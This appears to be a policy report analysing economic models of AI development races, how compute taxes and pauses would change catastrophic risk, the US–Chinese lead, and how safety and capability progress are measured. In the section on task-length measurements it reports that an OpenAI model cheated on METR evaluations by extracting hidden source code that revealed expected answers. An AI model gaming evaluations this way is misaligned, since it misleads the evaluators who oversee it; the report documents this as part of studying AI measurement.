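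In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. They compare *racing*, where both firms always go at top speed, with *pacing*, where the firms advance together along the threshold. The comparison is simplest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ.

If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to each firm's growth and λ to its hazard, so both prefer pacing together when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). But if a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing to the threshold reduces the firm's own capability growth and not its rival's, so the firm gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. It slows down only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, which is higher than the threshold for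 pacing together.

Between the two cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, with λ's equivalent at 0.9 and cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off if both paced. But if its rival is committed to racing, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by 1.5 percent, so the race continues.

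Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A higher *g* lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. Gan's developers instead speed up when safety research improves, because the two models represent safety progress differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold marks a speed that is completely safe, and progress raises it. In Gan's, every speed carries some danger, and progress makes all of them less dangerous. When Fudenberg and Koh lower the hazard above the threshold and leave *g* unchanged, racing becomes easier to sustain, as it does in Gan's model. The effect of safety progress on pacing therefore depends largely on whether developers can know that an AI model is safe or only that it is safer than it would have been a year earlier.

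Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss a tax, but one can be added to their model. If a tax lowers both firms' top speed from 1 to *u* and leaves *g* unchanged, the cutoffs become (*u* − *g*)(α − β) and (*u* − *g*)α. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and λ is 0.4. Without a tax, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If the tax cuts top speed to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing becomes possible. If it cuts top speed to 0.65, they fall to 0.15 and 0.3, and the firms no longer race forever. In this example, competition adds to the benefit of an equal slowdown instead of using it up, because each firm has less to gain by getting ahead.

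A one-off delay does much less. Suppose both firms start at the threshold and a tax stops them from advancing for 12 months. With *g* at 0.5, the threshold moves ahead by the distance the firms could cover in 6 months at top speed. If they then race, they close the gap in another 12 months and face the same danger as they would have without the tax, but 24 months later. The takeoff period in the model never ends, so firms that race forever are certain to have a catastrophe eventually, and the delay only postpones it.

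Pacing also requires firms to see each other's progress. In an extension, a firm can work on a stronger model in secret for some time before deploying it. If this lag is six months and *g* is 0.5, a firm that breaks the pace gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the lag is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour evaluators who work inside companies and can report on models before release. They also note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm to others, since the firms in the model lose only their own profits.

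### When developers choose how careful to be

In Gan's model, developers can race faster, but they can't cut the 5 percent of compute that goes to safety research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets developers choose how much compute to buy and how to split it between safety and performance. Apart from constant factors, performance is *P* = *X*ₚ^*b*, and safety, the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, is *s* = *X*ₛ^*a* / *P*^θ. Here *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

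A higher price for compute makes disaster less likely if θ is above *a*/*b* and more likely if it is below. If a developer halves both kinds of spending, *s* changes by a factor of (1/2)^(*a* − θ*b*). When *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 percent, which raises a 50 percent chance to 54 percent. When θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by 16 percent and the chance falls to 46 percent. Developers may also change how they split their spending, so Jensen and colleagues tested the rule numerically over many combinations of values. They describe it as a robust observation, not a proof.

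The model by Jensen and colleagues does not represent time, so this effect is separate from anything researchers learn during a delay. A tax could add a year of learning and still lead developers to take less care, if large amounts of compute help safety work more than stronger systems make it harder. Jensen and colleagues mention one piece of evidence in this direction, a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved similarly with size. But harmlessness in conversation is a poor guide to whether people can control a much more capable system, and θ for that problem is unknown.

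The paper also argues against taxing developers unequally, because making compute somewhat cheaper for one developer can raise the overall risk if its rivals cut corners to keep up. Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, uses "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of building a safe system, not a levy. Jensen doubts that changing the price of compute alone is an especially promising way to improve safety, and he prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit.

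In a related model, Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe start from a breakthrough that lets everyone build safer systems with little loss of performance. Years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to build something more powerful. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which explains the model, calls this *risk compensation* and compares it to how people behave with seatbelts or bicycle helmets. Seatbelts and helmets usually keep some of their benefit, but competition between AI companies can remove the whole safety gain.

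Companies can use up a safety gain this way only if they have room to become more powerful. If they already operate close to the *performance boundary*, where further gains are too expensive, they keep the whole benefit of safer methods. Small safety improvements therefore do the least good when companies are already fairly careful. In special cases an improvement can raise the total risk, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The 95 percent limit in Gan's race works like a performance boundary. Without it, a year's delay would leave the risk above 46 percent.

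Gan's figures assume fixed safety effort, which could bias them in either direction. He points out that developers in his game earn nothing from customers, so if they could choose, they would move customer compute into safety. When he requires every developer to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the racing developers raise capability research to 75 percent. The risk falls to 54 percent, but by his formulas it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept their old speed. Companies that also had to please customers might instead cut safety research to free chips for the race.

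Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a developer with no rivals that moves compute from its customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff period, and still reaches every level of capability on its original date. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. A developer with rivals would be tempted to give up some of that safety to move faster.

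### If the danger is smaller

The 75 percent starting risk affects how much harm the race does far more than it affects the share of a safety gain that developers give back. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent, so racing adds 21 points of risk rather than 69. Racing developers accept a month of delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction a common rule requires. The contest accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the forces, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario.

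Gan's formulas imply that the offset barely changes. A 25 percent higher yield would lower a 25 percent risk to about 19 percent if developers kept their old pace and to 20 percent in the race, so they would give back a little under a quarter of the gain. A year's delay would lower the risk to 12 percent, compared with 10 percent if they kept their old pace.

If the danger is smaller, the corrective charge falls to about 0.5 percent a month, but only because Gan infers the strength of the contest from the speed of the race. With less danger, a weaker contest is enough to explain why developers spend half their compute on research. If the contest were as strong as in the main scenario, the charge would stay at 2.7 percent. The developers would then race at the 95 percent limit and face a risk of about 29 percent. So someone who thinks AI is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes can't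 conclude that a small tax would be enough without also knowing how much companies gain by being first.

### If the contest takes another form

Gan's results depend heavily on how much a head start is worth. If the contest is half as decisive, developers spend 8 percent of compute on research and the risk is 49 percent, while if it is twice as decisive, they spend 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states competing for a dangerous military technology and similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

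The effect of a uniform tax also depends on how a lead translates into odds of winning. In Gan's contest, only the number of months between developers counts, so adding a year to every date changes nobody's odds. If the ratio of their dates counted instead, the same tax would weaken the race. If one developer finishes at month 10 and its rival at month 12, the ratio is 1.2. A year's delay moves these dates to 22 and 24, a ratio of 1.09, so the same two-month lead improves the odds less and developers have less reason to hurry. It is unclear which description is closer to the AI market. If customers can easily switch to a better model later, any head start is less valuable.

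The number of competitors also matters, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With two developers, Gan's race uses 11 percent research and has a 53 percent risk. With four or five, it runs at the limit and the risk rises to 81 percent.

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a short, simplified race and varied only how much risk unsafe development carried for the player who chose it. In unplanned, exploratory analyses, players' choices were related to what their opponent did and to their position in the race. If companies behave similarly, a tax that keeps every developer in the same position would leave those behind just as tempted to cut corners to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more hopeful about states that are only moderately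 hostile to each other. In their model, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and a tax that preserves the gap would not make catching up more likely.

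## How many months a tax buys, and when they fall

The earlier calculations mostly assume a one-year delay and don't specify what tax would produce it. A tax raises the price of compute, developers respond by buying less, and their research slows. Part of the effect is lost at each step. In Gan's takeoff model, doubling the price of compute would delay the end of the takeoff period by perhaps three to five months, and most of that delay would come while models are still weak.

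### A constant tax moves compute growth later

Suppose a tax at a constant rate leaves every developer with half the compute it would otherwise have. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, so a taxed developer's compute grows as fast as it would without the tax but stays six months behind. To widen the gap, the government would have to keep raising the rate.

Being six months behind in chips doesn't mean finishing six months late. Gan gives a formula for the month *T* in which a developer completes the takeoff period if it keeps its research share at *x*. With his numbers it becomes

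2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(*x*₀/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Here *x*₀ is the full-speed share of 50 percent, and 18 is the length of the full-speed takeoff in months. The formula holds because a developer has to do a fixed amount of research to cross the whole capability range. Research speed for a given model depends on the square root of research compute. That square root doubles every 12 months, so the research done by month *T* is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1).

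At full speed, the term in brackets is 1.83. With half the research compute, a developer works at 71 percent of its old speed, so the term has to be 1.41 times as large, or 2.59. Then 2^(*T*/12) is 3.59 and *T* is 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If the hazard functions stay the same and safety research keeps its 5 percent share, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 66 percent. In Gan's example, a rule makes developers halve their research share, but a tax that halved their research compute would slow them in the same way.

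The delay is shorter than six months because a taxed developer keeps working in the early months, though more slowly. The delay gets closer to six months the longer the tax has been in place, so a tax introduced years before the takeoff period would delay its end by almost six months. Cutting research compute to a quarter delays the end of the takeoff period by 8.6 months, out of a maximum of 12.

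These figures depend on Gan's assumption that research speed scales with the square root of compute. If speed fell in proportion to compute, halving compute would cause a delay of 5.4 months. If doubling the speed took sixteen times the compute, the delay would be only 2.6 months.

### When the months arrive

Gan also gives a formula for when a developer reaches each level of capability. The table uses it to extend his calculation to two taxes. One tax halves research compute throughout. The other starts at zero and rises so that research compute doubles every 12 months instead of every six.

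| Part of the capability range covered | Month reached without a tax | Month reached with half the research compute | Month reached with research compute growing half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 11.0 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Half | 15.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| Three quarters | 17.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| All | 18.0 | 22.1 | 22.5 |

Under the constant tax, developers reach the halfway point of the range 3.7 months late, which is about nine tenths of the total delay. Three quarters of the danger is in the second half, which the tax lengthens by only 0.4 months, from 2.9 to 3.3.

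A constant tax adds most of its months before developers reach the dangerous models, which helps if safety knowledge grows with calendar time. It adds only 0.4 months in the dangerous half. This weakens the objection that delay prolongs exposure, but it also means that researchers gain almost no useful time if they learn mainly from strong models.

The rising tax adds more time to the second half of the range, which then takes 4.2 months, 1.3 more than without a tax. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts compute by 1 percent, the tax rate would have to reach 100 percent after a year and about 270 percent by the end.

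On Gan's assumptions, though, the rising tax is worse. It delays the end by 4.5 months, slightly more than the constant tax does, but his formulas give a risk of 71 percent, compared with 66 percent under the constant tax. Developers reach the early levels with less added knowledge and then spend longer with the most dangerous models. A 4.1-month halt at the very start, with compute held fixed, would leave a risk of about 63 percent, lower than under either tax. The ranking could reverse if safety research became much more productive near the end.

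### From a tax rate to a cut in compute

How much compute a tax removes depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. No published study appears to estimate it for the compute that frontier developers use in research. The available estimates are for customers who buy the output of finished models, and come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models.

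Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run elasticities just above one. Their preferred method compares day-to-day price changes among providers that offer the same model, and they say they can't fully rule out that demand also affects prices. Lisk (2026) finds an average of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed market size.

Both estimates probably overstate the response to a tax on all providers. When one provider raises its price, customers can switch to another, but they can't avoid a uniform tax by switching. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists and some developers are very sensitive to price. One reason for the inelastic demand is that a few dollars of model use can save a programmer an hour.

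Research compute may respond differently. A company with a fixed budget for chips would have an elasticity of exactly one, because doubling the price halves what the budget buys. A company that thinks the race is worth a trillion dollars might borrow more and cut its compute very little. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose by almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and that customers with on-demand chips still refused to give them up. This suggests that buyers in that market cared more about keeping chips than about the price, but it doesn't measure elasticity, because rising demand caused the price rise.

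The table shows the delays that three different elasticities would imply. The value of 0.3 illustrates a weak response, and the other two are close to the ends of Lisk's range. The delays are calculated with Gan's formula and assume that sellers pass on the whole tax.

| Tax on compute | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6 percent less compute, 0.4 months | 16 percent less, 1.0 months | 22 percent less, 1.4 months |
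| 100 percent | 19 percent less, 1.2 months | 43 percent less, 3.3 months | 53 percent less, 4.5 months |
| 300 percent | 34 percent less, 2.4 months | 67 percent less, 6.8 months | 78 percent less, 9.6 months |

A tax of the size governments usually consider would therefore delay AI development by weeks. A delay of a full year would require research compute to fall by about 85 percent, which would take a tax of about 450 percent at an elasticity of 1.1 and more than 900 percent at 0.8. Nobody has seen how companies behave at such prices, so these rates are rough estimates.

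These estimates of the delay may be too high when chips are scarce. If factories already make as many chips as they can and buyers are waiting for more, a tax on everyone mainly reduces the sellers' profits, and developers as a group still get the same number of chips. SemiAnalysis describes a market like this in early 2026, when on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip. A tax on research compute alone could still delay development, because companies would move chips from research to serving customers.

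Developers might also replace compute with people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for research compute and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model the two are strong substitutes. If that is right, a tax could cut chip purchases sharply while slowing research only a little. In the other model, which accounts for the growing scale of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, and extra labour achieves little without more compute. Companies would then resist giving up chips, but each chip they did give up would slow their research more. The paper notes that its data are limited.

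### What happens when the tax ends

The main objection to a temporary tax is that unused chips and algorithms would build up while it lasts, so progress might jump when it ends. Researchers would then have less time with each new model than without a tax.

By Gan's formulas, an overhang could cancel about a third of the reduction in risk from a pause. Suppose developers stop capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period but keep accumulating chips, so that they have four times as much compute when they resume. If they return to the usual 50 percent research share, they finish at month 23.2, only 5.2 months late, and cross the dangerous second half of the range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The risk is about 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if compute had stood still during the pause. The pause still lowers risk, because researchers had a year to learn.

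A temporary tax causes less lasting delay. Suppose a tax halves research compute for a year and then ends. If developers immediately have all the compute they would have had without it, only 1.7 months of delay remain. That is the worst case, since it requires someone to have made the missing chips and kept them ready. If compute instead keeps growing from its lower level, the delay stays at 4.1 months.

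Gan replies to the objection that a developer doesn't have to use its extra compute to go faster. A developer that starts a year late has four times the compute, so it can repeat the original path exactly, one year later, by giving capability research one eighth of its compute instead of half. If the freed three eighths all go to safety research, researchers learn almost twice as fast while capabilities rise, and by Gan's formulas the risk falls to about 15 percent.

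The same accumulated compute can therefore lower the risk a great deal or raise it, depending on how developers use it. Competing developers would have strong reason to put the spare chips into capability research, and ending the tax wouldn't stop them. A government that wanted the safer outcome would need to limit the share of compute they put into that research when it ended the tax, or lower the rate gradually.

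### Whether other technologies have jumped after a pause

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a researcher's search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, which found no good example of overhang. A good example would have been a steady trend interrupted by an outside event, followed by rapid growth back to the trend because the technology's main input had kept improving.

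The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and once record-breakers could buy them, speeds rose very quickly for two years. The record didn't quite return to its old trend, and another pause followed. Few people spent much money on land speed records, so developers of an important technology might have used the new engines sooner.

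Bandwidth in optical cables did pause and then catch up, but the pause came from a technical problem that took three simultaneous improvements to solve, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a policy. The United States banned alcohol and later reversed the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that producers came back with much lower costs, although the researcher could not find the cost data to check. The forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* raises the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. The navies of the other great powers showed no such pattern.

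The researcher gives several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary restriction completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Restrictions also drive away investors and young researchers, who may not come back. And developers of a restricted technology buy less of its main input, which slows improvement of that input too.

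That last reason, which Calero also gives, applies strongly to a compute tax, because AI is one of the main markets for the chips it uses. But AI may differ from most technologies, according to a comment on the AI Impacts post. Progress in most technologies is limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

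The historical search is evidence that a sudden jump is less likely than the objection assumes, but it can't settle the question because few of the technologies in those graphs had an input that doubled every six months. Ending a tax abruptly would be riskier than keeping it or phasing it out.

### Developers the tax does not reach

A tax that covers American but not Chinese companies delays only some developers. How long it can safely delay them then depends partly on how far behind the Chinese companies are.

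The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It calls this *drafting*, after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones (*distillation*), copy methods that others have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after its first release.

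Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap may be two months longer, because American companies delay releasing their best models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover about half of that by distilling American models.

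These numbers give a rough estimate of how much a tax on American developers would shrink their lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months of lead. Halving American compute would cut the lead that compute provides from 13 months to about 10. If distillation still erased half of that lead, the actual lead would shrink from about 6.5 months to about 5. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on American compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

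That estimate could change in America's favour if American companies release fewer strong models, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. It could also change if companies succeed in blocking distillation, which would move the lead towards 13 months. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China still offer access to American models.

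Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the same problem with a country that starts six months behind and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's work. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, and Gan uses this to explain the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up with a halted leader would take about a year. In the model, a leader that only slows down keeps its lead as long as it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, and a tax that halved that share would still leave it at 25 percent. Gan inferred the 81 percent from assumed lags and did not measure it.

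Even if the leading country keeps its lead, the other country's models can still cause a catastrophe. When both countries race in Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. If only the leader slows down, by the constant amount that lowers this risk most without losing the lead, the chance is still 57 percent, and the follower accounts for 33 of those points. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the follower would go on to complete its own dangerous stretch of development.

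The timing of the delay also matters. In this model, a ceiling on monthly hazard raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that makes developers do research with old models raises it to 87 percent, although both lower the leader's own risk. They slow the leader late, when the follower can catch up and have equally dangerous models. A tax that rises as models improve could have a milder version of the same problem, while a constant tax mostly avoids it by slowing developers early.

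If both countries taxed compute, neither would have to fear an open race, but each could still advance in secret. In Gan's example of an agreed pause, at the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader, but after a year it would need 8.6 and after two years 5.7, because its chips keep accumulating. The leader would have less and less time to notice and respond. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would stop being worth the cost of monitoring after about 11 months instead of 19. A constant tax wouldn't slow that growth, so a tax meant to help such an agreement last would have to rise in both countries.

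## How fast safety knowledge is growing compared with capability

The benefit of slowing AI development with a tax depends on how much safety researchers learn during the delay. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. That would require knowing how likely a model of a given capability is to cause a catastrophe, and how much less likely it would be if the same model arrived a year later. No such catastrophes have happened, so the available evidence is indirect: how long a task AI models can complete, how much effort companies put into safety, how much AI helps with safety research, and how well testers can still check what a model is doing.

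A uniform tax adds months but also delays new models, so it matters whether the safety evidence changes as time passes or as new models appear.

### How good a measurement would have to be

In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, so the danger from a model of any given capability halves about every eight months. If developers used all their compute for safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months.

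Gan asks how sure a regulator would have to be of this rate before promising both a low hazard and a short delay. The hazard limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no milestone may be more than a year late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the three companies' combined limit. Reducing it to the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months. The companies have 30 months, which is the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the year's delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the learning would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

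Gan gets the risk down to 8 percent with a policy that requires a year of safety research before any further development. The policy achieves both promised results if research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes.

No policy works if a month of ordinary research removes less than 4.8 percent of later hazard, and Gan's policy works if a month of research removes 5.8 percent. A regulator would need to know whether the true figure is below or above that narrow range, but none of the existing evidence can distinguish 5 percent from 1 percent.

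### The length of task a model can complete

Capability is easier to measure. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it would complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays programmers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists to do most of its more than 100 tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

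Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every four and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months.

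The newest figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure is exact, the horizon doubled every eight months between the two models at the low end of that range and every six weeks at the high end. METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if its tasks include some the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In January 2026, METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

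Models also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended so heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts that the figure is weak evidence of what the model could do without cheating.

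In November 2026, METR replaced its chart with one based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a general score for AI models that Epoch AI calculates from their results on many benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. If that length doubles every four months, the index should rise by about 15 points a year. This link doesn't make either measure more reliable, because both rely on tasks that a computer can mark. A point on the index also isn't a fixed amount of ability, because the spacing of the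 scale comes from the statistical model behind it. A rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160.

OpenAI has proposed another measure for pacing AI development. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published how the *perplexity* of its models after initial training has improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. It changes smoothly and doesn't depend on whether a model cheats at tasks, but it is far from being a measure of danger.

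### Whether capability growth has doubled

These measures became much more important in November 2026, when METR reported that AI was already speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal test results and data on compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

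The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it saw more data.

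The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

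Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that some critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

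Employees report a far larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were really 12 times as productive, they would probably have more than doubled progress, unless something else was holding them back. METR considers such reports hard to interpret.

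Data on everyday work inside AI companies suggest that models can handle only much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths predicted from the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people used to time them have little background in the problem, but Naam argues that the gap is also growing. He adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and concedes that the size of this adjustment is uncertain.

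OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid improvement on real work. Between March and October, the success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers.

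### How much faster safety research would have to go

If AI doubles the pace of capability research, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each new model. Whether that raises the risk depends on how much AI also speeds up safety research. An extension of Gan's formulas can show how the two interact. Suppose developers reach each level of capability twice as fast as in his scenario, so that takeoff lasts 9 months instead of 18, while safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of compute and the underlying dangers of each model stay the same.

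| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Risk without a delay | Risk after a 12-month delay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's scenario | As in Gan's scenario | 75 percent | 40 percent |
| Doubled | Unchanged | 87 percent | 53 percent |
| Doubled | 1.5 times as fast | 77 percent | 28 percent |
| Doubled | Doubled | 65 percent | 13 percent |

If safety research doesn't speed up, the risk rises from 75 to 87 percent. To keep the risk at 75 percent, safety research would have to go about 1.6 times as fast. It doesn't have to double its speed, because a shorter takeoff also means dangerous models are in use for less time.

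A year's delay lowers the risk by 34 points in the second row, almost the same as in the first. In the last two rows it lowers the risk by about 50 points, because researchers with better tools learn more in the same year. So people who expect AI to greatly help safety research should value a delay most.

The calculation assumes that the doubling comes entirely from AI and lasts throughout the takeoff period. METR's estimate covers one company over one year, and Gan gives no way to convert task lengths or index points into his scale of capability. The table can therefore show what a doubling would mean for risk if it continued, but not what the risk is now.

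### Whether AI helps safety research as much

AI has improved fastest at work whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America explains that *reinforcement learning*, training by trial and reward, has driven progress in coding and mathematics for this reason. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step.

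No program can verify that an AI model is safe. Some parts of safety research, such as building a system that monitors an agent or running thousands of tests, resemble ordinary engineering, and AI should speed these up about as much as it speeds up other programming. But deciding what to test for and whether a good result means anything takes judgment that is hard to score.

METR's November update tested this kind of judgment directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which is a large part of METR's own work. METR's staff scored the results and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand how models handle open-ended tasks.

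These results suggest that AI currently speeds up safety research less than capability research, though METR didn't measure either speed directly. The gap depends on the mix of work in each. Suppose AI makes engineering three times as fast and doesn't help with anything else. If engineering is three quarters of capability research, capability research doubles in speed. If engineering is half of safety research, safety research goes 1.5 times as fast. These illustrative proportions correspond to the third row of the table, where the acceleration leaves the risk almost unchanged. If engineering made up only a quarter of safety research, AI would make it just 1.2 times as fast, and the risk would rise.

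Much of the help that models can already give safety researchers is useful now. Once a model can run tests or monitor a training run, researchers can use it every month, whether or not a stronger one appears. Someone who thinks safety follows capability could still take METR's result as support, arguing that the valuable help will come from later models because today's can't design a useful evaluation and later ones might. New models do help researchers learn faster, but how much they learn also depends on how long they work at that rate.

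The tax could reduce the help that AI agents give safety researchers, because agents run on compute. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's usage reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. When surveyed, the median researcher was willing to give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months. If researchers value agents that highly, a tax on all compute might lead them to cut other uses first, such as large experiments. Exempting safety research from the tax would avoid the problem, but tax officials would need to know which research was for safety.

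### How much effort goes into safety

OpenAI publishes one of the few figures for growth in safety work in 2026. Its documented workweeks in safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its main research areas. Both new hires and existing researchers who changed projects contributed to the increase. At that rate, workweeks would double about every ten months.

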